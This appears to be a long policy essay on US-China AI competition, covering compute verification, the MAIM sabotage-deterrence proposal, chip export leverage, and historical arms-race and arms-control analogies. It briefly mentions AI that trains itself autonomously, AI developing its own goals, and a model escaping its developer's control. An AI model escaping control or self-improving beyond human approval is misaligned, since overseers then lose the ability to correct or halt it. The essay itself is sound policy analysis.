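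Military data centres are the hardest to check, because neither government is likely to let its rival monitor them. But exempting them would make them an obvious place to hide a prohibited training run. The two governments could instead declare how many chips each military site holds and limit the total, without revealing what the chips are used for. Each would still accept some risk that the other was training a model there, but a low enough limit would keep that risk small.

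### What could be ready in time?

Estimates of how soon verification could work differ partly because they concern different tools. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would install purpose-built devices in existing data centres, which would avoid the long wait for redesigned chips. Baker and colleagues agree that countries could eventually have several independent checks, but expect that a determined government could get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

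The United States and China have not begun working together on verification. Neither has said how it would monitor their November understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures. The governments could start by testing meters and inspection procedures at a data centre with no sensitive models, while experts from both countries tried to cheat. Neither side would have to reveal much, and both could find weaknesses in the meters and procedures before an agreement relied on them.

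## Could threats make a rival slow down?

A government that cannot check whether its rival is keeping an agreement might try threats instead. Some American strategists expect countries to threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival total dominance. Others want the United States to threaten to restrict China's supply of chips unless it joins a mutual slowdown. Threats don't require a treaty or inspectors, but they can provoke a conflict.

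### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think rivals might attack a superintelligence project rather than let one country gain a decisive military advantage. A government that expects such an attack has less reason to try for dominance, because it will probably lose the project before finishing it.

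Sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then interfere secretly, for example with a cyberattack that spoils a training run, and later attack more openly. The last resort would be a physical attack on data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already face this threat, and they deny calling for attacks. Much of their advice is about keeping the threat from leading to war. They want governments to make clear in advance what each step would mean, and to build data centres far from cities.

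### When would an attack make sense?

War usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway: they hide how strong and determined they are, and they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that both reasons apply to superintelligence, especially the lack of trust. A country about to build it cannot prove that it would keep its promises once nobody could punish it for breaking them.

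A simple calculation shows how this could lead to an attack. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a probability p of making the rival dominant, which would cost the government L. An attack has a probability q of preventing this and costs K, including any retaliation. Attacking is then worthwhile if

p × q × L > K.

With L = 100, q = 0.5 and K = 10, the government attacks once p is above 20 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, about four in five of the projects it attacks just above that threshold would never have made the rival dominant. But if L is only 15, the government never attacks, even if it is certain that the rival will succeed.

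How much a country would suffer by losing the race depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that advanced AI could easily disable a nuclear arsenal. The weapons can run on technology from the 1950s, they are not connected to networks, and submarines are hard to find because seawater distorts the sounds they make. If the arsenals survived, the loser would have less influence abroad and do worse in proxy wars, but it could still deter an invasion. Few governments would risk a nuclear war to avoid that kind of loss.

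Governments might nevertheless believe that their nuclear arsenals were about to become useless. Goldstein and Salib warn that these governments could then let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if nobody sabotaged anything.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD, in which a country that launches a nuclear attack can expect its own destruction in return. Under MAIM, a rival instead acts before the dangerous capability exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That is a closer comparison than MAD, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the United States and China both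 have them.

The penalty under MAIM is also much smaller. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may as well try. The formula for deterring a cheat applies here too. If success is worth ten times what the country would lose through sabotage, the chance of sabotage must exceed about 91 per cent to deter the country from trying.

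Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to defence, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it still refused to negotiate, other countries would know what it intended. This is a good argument that threats can slow a rival, but not that they can stop one. *Against racing to AGI* similarly expects deterrence to slow AI development rather than halt it permanently. That could be enough for supporters of pacing, who want only a delay.

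Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side can protect its weapons, because then neither can win by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if labs became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of a missile attack would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to protect projects so heavily that a rival would see it as an escalation. That advice is hard to follow because the defences that block sabotage also keep criminals out and stop rivals from stealing model weights. The United States cannot easily secure its labs against Chinese theft while leaving them open to Chinese sabotage.

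### Could a government see the danger and stop it in time?

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the plan works only if outsiders can tell when a project reaches a certain level and an attack at that point prevents further progress.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, so governments would depend on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja think lax security at most labs makes spying easy. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that expects to hide its project still has little reason to fear sabotage.

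They propose drawing the line at fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which they call *intelligence recursion*. David Abecassis objects that this stage could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years, and that governments could choose an earlier line if necessary.

A more immediate difficulty is that labs may cross the line gradually. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese developer Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A lab with such a model could still say that people approve each experiment, and a rival would have to judge whether that approval was a real check.

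Hendrycks and Khoja say a red line need not be exact to deter a rival. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threat by shutting down the power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while two governments could look at the same lab and honestly disagree about whether its research had become autonomous.

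China would also have to take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten anyone over it. Hendrycks and Khoja report that two of MAIM's critics, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt governments have this much foresight. The evidence from China is mixed. In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. That suggests some official concern, but the article did not call for a slowdown and may not represent government policy. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AI to match human ability but not to far surpass it.

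A state's ability to sabotage a rival's AI work is less in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They think a powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. However, a country could keep copies of its models elsewhere and resume work on other chips, so one successful attack might delay it by only a few months.

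Controlling escalation would be harder. The same data centres may serve hospitals, banks and millions of other customers, so the public could see an attack on a training run as an attack on the country. Secret sabotage is less provocative, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker, because the risk alone is a deterrent. But the steps work as warnings only if the victim understands who is objecting and why. A lab could also mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

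Countries with weak AI industries have fewer mild options for stopping a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country like Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. They see this as a danger of building superintelligence rather than a fault in MAIM. But an understanding between the United States and China about the steps of escalation would therefore not protect either from a desperate third country.

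### Using China's need for chips as leverage

Trade restrictions are a less violent threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that, to encourage a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten *throttling*, which means restricting China's access to what it needs to develop AI. The premise looks sound, given China's complaints about containment.

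Under such a deal, China would slow down, so the United States could slow its own labs with less fear of losing its lead. China would keep its access to American technology and would be safer from an American breakthrough that it could never match. To satisfy Goldstein and Salib's premise, the terms would also have to let China catch up eventually, for example under a shared ceiling on training compute. If China refused, it would face tighter restrictions while American labs carried on.

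The immediate damage to China would be modest. If Chinese firms lost all the compute they rent abroad, nearly a quarter of China's total, the American lead would grow by about 1.3 months, at the rate used earlier of 3.25 months per doubling of compute. Some firms that depend on rented chips would suffer much more, but smuggled chips already in China would keep working. Throttling would do more harm over time, adding another 3.25 months to the lead if it stopped China's compute from growing while American compute doubled.

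The threat is partly believable. Washington can restrict exports without China's consent, and it did so again in November. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add further controls to the annual defence bill. But it notes that Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively. China could retaliate again because it processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

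China also has to believe that the United States will not carry out its threats if China agrees to slow down. The November controls weakened that belief, because Washington imposed them without offering a deal on the pace of AI development. If Congress wrote such controls into law, China would take the threat more seriously but would have less faith in a president's promise to lift them. American officials may not want to lift them anyway, because if throttling keeps the United States ahead, they have little reason to offer China a deal that lets it catch up.

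China might also decide that it can do without American chips. In December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* described the American decision to sell China more chips as a concession that gained Washington little because China did not want them. This probably understates Chinese demand, given how many chips Chinese firms smuggle and rent. Still, American leverage will shrink as China's own chip industry grows, so the threat is most useful if Washington makes it soon and attaches a specific offer.

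### Threats and agreements compared

| | Threat of sabotage | Threat to restrict chips | Agreement to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, with existing spies and hackers | Weeks or months to make a rule; longer to affect new models | Probably years for a deal with strong verification |
| Trust required | That the rival will not attack a project that stays within the line | That supplies will continue if China slows down | That the other side is complying, unless inspectors can check |
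| Risk of war | Highest, especially after a physical attack | Lower, but a trade war is likely | Lowest while both sides comply |
| If someone misreads a signal | An attack on a harmless project, or retaliation for an accident | Unnecessary sanctions, which a government can reverse | A dispute or an extra inspection; at worst, the agreement collapses |

Agreements are slow partly because governments start with little trust in each other. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist describes telling a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Some people in Beijing may therefore see arms control itself as a way to lose.

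Whether threats would help or hurt depends on which game the United States and China are playing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In a stag hunt, where holding back pays off only if the other side does the same, a threat could do harm by suggesting that the country making it will not hold back.

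Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks the contest is closer to *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver can win by seeming reckless, but that would alarm a partner in a stag hunt, who needs reassurance. Kluth borrows the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. Neither side would start a catastrophe on purpose, but each can frighten the other by making an accidental one more likely.

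Hendrycks and Khoja think threats could lead to agreements. Governments that fear sabotage have a reason to open their data centres to inspectors, and inspections could gradually replace spying. This is plausible because wary governments are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce. Agreements can also include threats of force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for an international moratorium whose members would, as a last resort, bomb a data centre that broke the rules. A threat written into a treaty is less likely to surprise anyone, because the parties have agreed on what would trigger it and what counts as evidence.

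Other proposals try to make an attack less tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would believe such assurances. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines restraint and assurances with resilience, so that a country can better withstand a rival's AI. Resilience is also central to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

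A country can build resilience without believing anyone's promises. In the calculation above, resilience reduces L, the loss from a rival's success, which raises the level of suspicion at which an attack becomes worthwhile. It could also weaken MAIM, because a country that protects its AI industry from attack is harder to deter by threatening sabotage.

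## Which past races led competitors to accept danger?

The danger a country accepts in a race depends on what it believes about its rival, and such beliefs have sometimes been badly wrong. In the 1940s and again in the late 1950s, the United States hurried to build nuclear weapons partly because it overestimated what an enemy was building. In 1949 it made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast a rival was moving. Boeing faced a real competitor and still took unnecessary risks with the 737 MAX.

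### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German bombs could fall on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did.

He was roughly right about what they knew but wrong about what their government would do, as Germany decided against a crash programme that same month. Its armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). German scientists kept studying reactors only on a small scale.

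The article accepts that the American scientists were right to start, given how little they knew. If there was even a one in five chance that Hitler would get the bomb first, going ahead was reasonable, although the fear would prove false four times out of five. It is harder to defend continuing for the same reason once the evidence had changed:

- End of 1943: British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere.
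- January 1944: General Leslie Groves, who runs the Manhattan Project, replies that he cannot accept this as final while any doubt remains.
- June 1944: Secretary of War Henry Stimson tells congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense.
- November 1944: papers captured in Strasbourg show that Germany has no bomb and is far behind even in reactor research, as the mission's scientific leader recalls in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.
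- July 1945: the United States tests its first bomb. It drops two on Japan the next month.

Groves had set a standard of proof that intelligence could hardly ever meet, because failing to find a bomb project does not prove that none exists. By the time proof arrived, the project had other purposes. Some scientists hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly, although CERN Courier notes that they knew Japan could not build one.

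Joseph Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. He was the only scientist to leave because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

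Joseph Rotblat, who quit the Manhattan Project, thought most of his colleagues had no moral doubts about the work. Those who did usually told him they stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives, or feared for their careers. Few of them could have learned from his example, because the security service made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. It had also compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, though its chief admitted the file was worthless.

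The main risk the project's leaders accepted was a nuclear arms race after the war. The physicist Niels Bohr discussed this danger with Rotblat in 1944. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists warned in a petition that if rival powers had nuclear weapons, every city would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

Supporters of a state-led AI project cite the Manhattan Project as a model, while others cite it as a warning. The online essay *Are you really in a race?* warns that people who worry about AI safety may one day support an American sprint to build human-level AI because they wrongly believe that China is sprinting too. It advises them to find out first whether they are in a race.

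One important weakness of the comparison is that the US government ran the Manhattan Project and could have ended it. The project cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output in 1944, and AI spending could take about six times that share next year. Most of the AI money comes from companies that expect to earn it back from customers. Proof that China was not racing would remove a common argument against slowing down, but the American labs would still be competing with one another.

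### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, American officials only began to worry that year that Soviet missiles were ahead of their own. They feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and could then attack or blackmail the United States without risking retaliation.

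The table shows how estimates of the Soviet force changed. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). In the first column of figures, the last joint estimate is for September and the others are for the middle of the year.

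| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The CIA's 1960 forecast was therefore between six and 15 times the later joint estimate. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961, while the United States had about 40.

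Better information corrected the error. Gresham writes that the estimates of Soviet missiles became a credible basis for policy only once Corona, an American spy satellite, and other new sources were available. Analysts could then compare suspected sites with known Soviet launch areas, and they found that many had no missiles. They concluded that the Soviet Union had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design.

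The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". This may have made the Soviet Union look stronger for a while, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis, but that the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights caused it. The CIA was defending its own record, but the tests were real and would have alarmed people whatever the agency had estimated.

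Budget interests probably influenced the estimates too. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs and long-range bombers, gave the highest figure both times, and a large Soviet force was a good argument for a larger Air Force budget. The Army's and Navy's estimates were much closer to the truth in 1960. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, officials sidelined the two services' dissent and kept the real size of the Soviet force secret for years.

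By 1961 the fear had shaped what the United States built. *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the fear brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That seems high, because the essay's timeline includes a failed American missile test in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success. The United States was going to build ICBMs anyway, so the fear more likely affected how many it built and how fast. War on the Rocks describes Cold War studies that questioned whether "arms race" usefully described what the two countries bought, partly out of concern that a simple action-reaction model had led to bad American policy.

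The United States accepted the danger of a faster kind of war, in which ICBMs arrive so quickly that a president has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. It kept the missiles even after correcting the mistake that had led it to build them. In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, in which a system that works well creates pressure to buy it (Miller and Arbatov, *Mad Momentum Redux?*).

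Analysts had overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, but the broader Soviet military threat in 1961 was real. The September estimate that cut the ICBM count also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's European allies.

Once an AI model is on sale, rivals can check it, as the American and British governments did with Kimi K3, and this is easier than checking missiles was in 1960. The missile gap is a better comparison for unreleased models and secret projects, where officials have to rely on spies, rumours and a rival's boasts. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake, so a country could spend heavily trying to match an ability its rival does not have.

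### Boeing and Airbus

The Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning that self-regulation fails under competitive pressure. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, a US House committee found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*.

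Instead of designing a new plane, Boeing updated one that regulators had first approved in 1967. The new version had larger engines, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilot. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the wish to save time and money affected three parts of the work:

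- **Design.** MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes, false readings from this sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.
- **Training.** In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later had it removed from the pilots' manual, so pilots did not know it existed.
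- **Disclosure.** A warning that should have told pilots when the plane's sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but postponed the repair and did not immediately tell airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.

In March 2016, Boeing approved a change that made MCAS more powerful. Only hours later, it asked the FAA to take the system out of the manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The chief project engineer said that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor. He said he also did not know that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot called "catastrophic".

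There is stronger evidence that Boeing made these decisions than that competition from Airbus caused them. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes the report's finding about competition and objects that it rests partly on a newspaper article. Democratic staff wrote the congressional report without their Republican colleagues. Boeing's records show that employees wanted to avoid extra cost and training, but a company without a rival might have wanted that too. Competition probably made delay more expensive, because airlines that did not want to wait or retrain their pilots could buy from Airbus.

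The case is most useful for judging proposals to put evaluators inside AI labs. The FAA let some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. One of them asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and another raised concerns after a test flight in 2016, but Boeing colleagues dismissed those concerns. A third had agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. People with inside access noticed the fault, but they worked for the company and did not stop it. An embedded evaluator would need to be independent of the lab and able to warn someone with the power to act.

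Unlike AI, aviation has long-established safety standards and a regulator that can ground every plane of a given type. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had met the rules, so a frontier lab could also meet its legal duties and still release a dangerous model. Grounding the MAX ended the immediate danger, but nobody could do the same for a model whose weights were already public or that had escaped its developer's control.

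### When the rival was closer than expected

Like Airbus, the Soviet Union was a real competitor. It tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, although American scientists, officers and intelligence analysts had agreed that 1953 was the earliest likely date, according to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence. The United States had correctly judged in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time for the war, but it underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have one.

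The surprise shows why it is risky to slow down by as much as an estimated lead allows. American labs that gave up six months of a lead that officials put at seven would fall behind if the estimate were two months too high. A slower pace therefore needs a margin for error and a way to speed up again.

Spying on the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union catch up, so the American sprint also shortened its own lead. The first Soviet atomic test therefore does not show that faster American work would have kept the United States safe. The American monopoly lasted four years, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites it to argue that an AI lead would not last either. It puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, less than most other estimates.

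China's strong AI models do not prove that it is hurrying to build superintelligence. Chinese companies can compete for customers without a national plan to reach superintelligence first, just as German physicists could study reactors without working on a bomb. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says China leads in putting AI into physical machines, while the United States leads in larger and more sophisticated models. But some Chinese developers do want AI that can train itself, so the evidence about their aims is mixed.

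American analysts faced a similar question about Soviet intentions in 1961. They thought the Soviet Union could later add 100 or even 150 ICBM launchers a year, but only after a large building programme that the United States would probably see. A country with that kind of warning can safely wait. Building new data centres for a Chinese AI sprint would give similar warning, but switching existing chips from serving customers to training would not.

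## Which past agreements restrained a dangerous technology, and why?

Rival governments have kept limits on weapons when they could count what they were limiting and no side felt very vulnerable. The naval treaty of 1922 and the missile agreements of 1972 held for years for these reasons, though each country then put more effort into weapons the agreements didn't cover. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy failed partly because each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. The ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. Biologists restrained themselves in 1975, before their work was worth much money.

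### The Baruch Plan, 1946

At the end of the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials thought it should give them up. They did not expect the monopoly to last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

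In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a weapon. The group thought inspection alone would fail because inspectors in a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended. If only the authority could run such plants, any other plant would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, none would be far ahead.

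Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the talks, changed the plan before he presented it at the United Nations in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different one a few days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The UN authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The authority manages dangerous activities; private companies mine and refine | Governments keep what they have |
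| American bombs | Handed over in stages once the authority exists | Kept while a survey of Soviet resources takes place | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Relies on openness and cooperation | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Set by each country's own law |
| Security Council veto | Not a main concern | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Each official plan asked the other side to take the larger risk first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs. If the process then broke down, the Americans would still have their monopoly and would know far more about Soviet mines and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. Under the Gromyko Plan, the United States would destroy its bombs and then depend on Soviet law to punish Soviet cheating. Both countries would still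 have their scientists, so whichever hid its work better could be the first to build new bombs.

In public, Baruch objected most to the Soviet demand for a veto. The veto probably mattered little, because nobody could punish a great power without threatening war, whatever the Security Council's rules were.

Smaller steps might have shared the risk better. In November 1945 Bush had suggested that the countries first exchange basic science, then admit UN inspectors while gradually releasing more practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end, so the Soviet Union would still have had to trust that the biggest American concession would come.

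By the second half of 1946, neither the American nor the Soviet government was negotiating in earnest. American officials had given up hope of an agreement and continued the talks for propaganda. Soviet officials continued them for propaganda too, and in the hope of learning about the American programme. In December the UN commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs during the talks, which lasted until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, according to the online essay *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*.

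The failure is weak evidence that international ownership cannot work, because neither government really tried it. The experts' design also relied on a safeguard that would not have worked even if the two governments had agreed. They planned to supply power stations with "denatured" uranium that nobody could use in a weapon, but no such material exists.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan, although some revived its idea of international control in 2024. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the plan shows how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit everyone.

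The dispute over the order of steps is more useful for AI than the dispute over ownership. The plan in Amodei's September essay would preserve the democracies' lead until the last step, coordination with China, though he writes that the steps need not come strictly in order. A Chinese negotiator could still make Gromyko's complaint that the leading country wants to inspect its rival's facilities while keeping its own advantage.

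In 1946, governments controlled all atomic work and it earned almost nothing, whereas private companies develop AI and already sell it around the world. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding to a country's power. Finally, everyone in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and AI has not caused a comparable disaster.

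Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, thinks an agreement on AI will also require a disaster. He told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that he expects Trump to negotiate directly with Xi after an AI incident that kills people. Fear helped in 1946, when it led the United States to adopt a plan that would normally have looked naive. But it didn't make the American and Soviet governments trust each other, and an AI disaster that one country blamed on another could reduce trust between them.

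### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that their taxpayers did not want to pay for. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. In February 1922 the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total weight of each navy's *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were each allowed 175,000 tons. They all also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building new capital ships for ten years.

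Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its planners believed that an American fleet would need to be one and a half times as strong as theirs to win after crossing the Pacific. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong, which was less than it would need. At 60 per cent, a ratio of 5:3, it would be 1.67 times as strong. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60.

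In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify new bases across much of the western Pacific. Japan accepted similar limits on some of its islands. An American fleet would therefore have to fight a long way from its nearest large repair yard, which made having fewer ships much less dangerous for Japan. The United States avoided a naval race that it could afford but Congress did not want to fund, and Britain kept naval equality with the richer United States.

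The treaty had no inspectors. Battleships take years to build, usually in shipyards that foreign diplomats can see, and the signatories promised to tell one another the dates and dimensions of each replacement ship. This was enough to count battleships, but not to check the weight of smaller ships. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit, and their governments understated the ships' weight.

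Navies continued to compete in what the treaty still allowed. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built them up to the size and gun limits. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty permitted, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

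Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, and when the United States and Britain refused, it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. They had stopped the race in battleships for almost 15 years, a long time for an agreement between countries that would soon be at war.

This is the best precedent for a fixed ratio between the United States and China. It partly supports Salib and Goldstein's premise that China will not accept permanent second place. Japan accepted second place for a while because the ban on bases made it safer, then left when its politics changed and it was not offered equality. An AI ratio would probably need similar compensation, and perhaps a set date for narrowing the gap.

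Smaller powers also have complaints. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha points out that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow India. France had a similar grievance in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty gave it the same tonnage as Italy.

Battleships earned no revenue, however, so a navy that scrapped one lost a weapon but saved money, while a lab that gives up a model loses sales. A new battleship also took three years or more to build, which gave rivals plenty of warning if a country left the treaty, whereas a large training run on existing chips can finish in a month.

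### The missile agreements of 1972

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, whichever struck first. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, while separate limits covered submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites, with 100 interceptor missiles at each. They later cut the limit to one site each.

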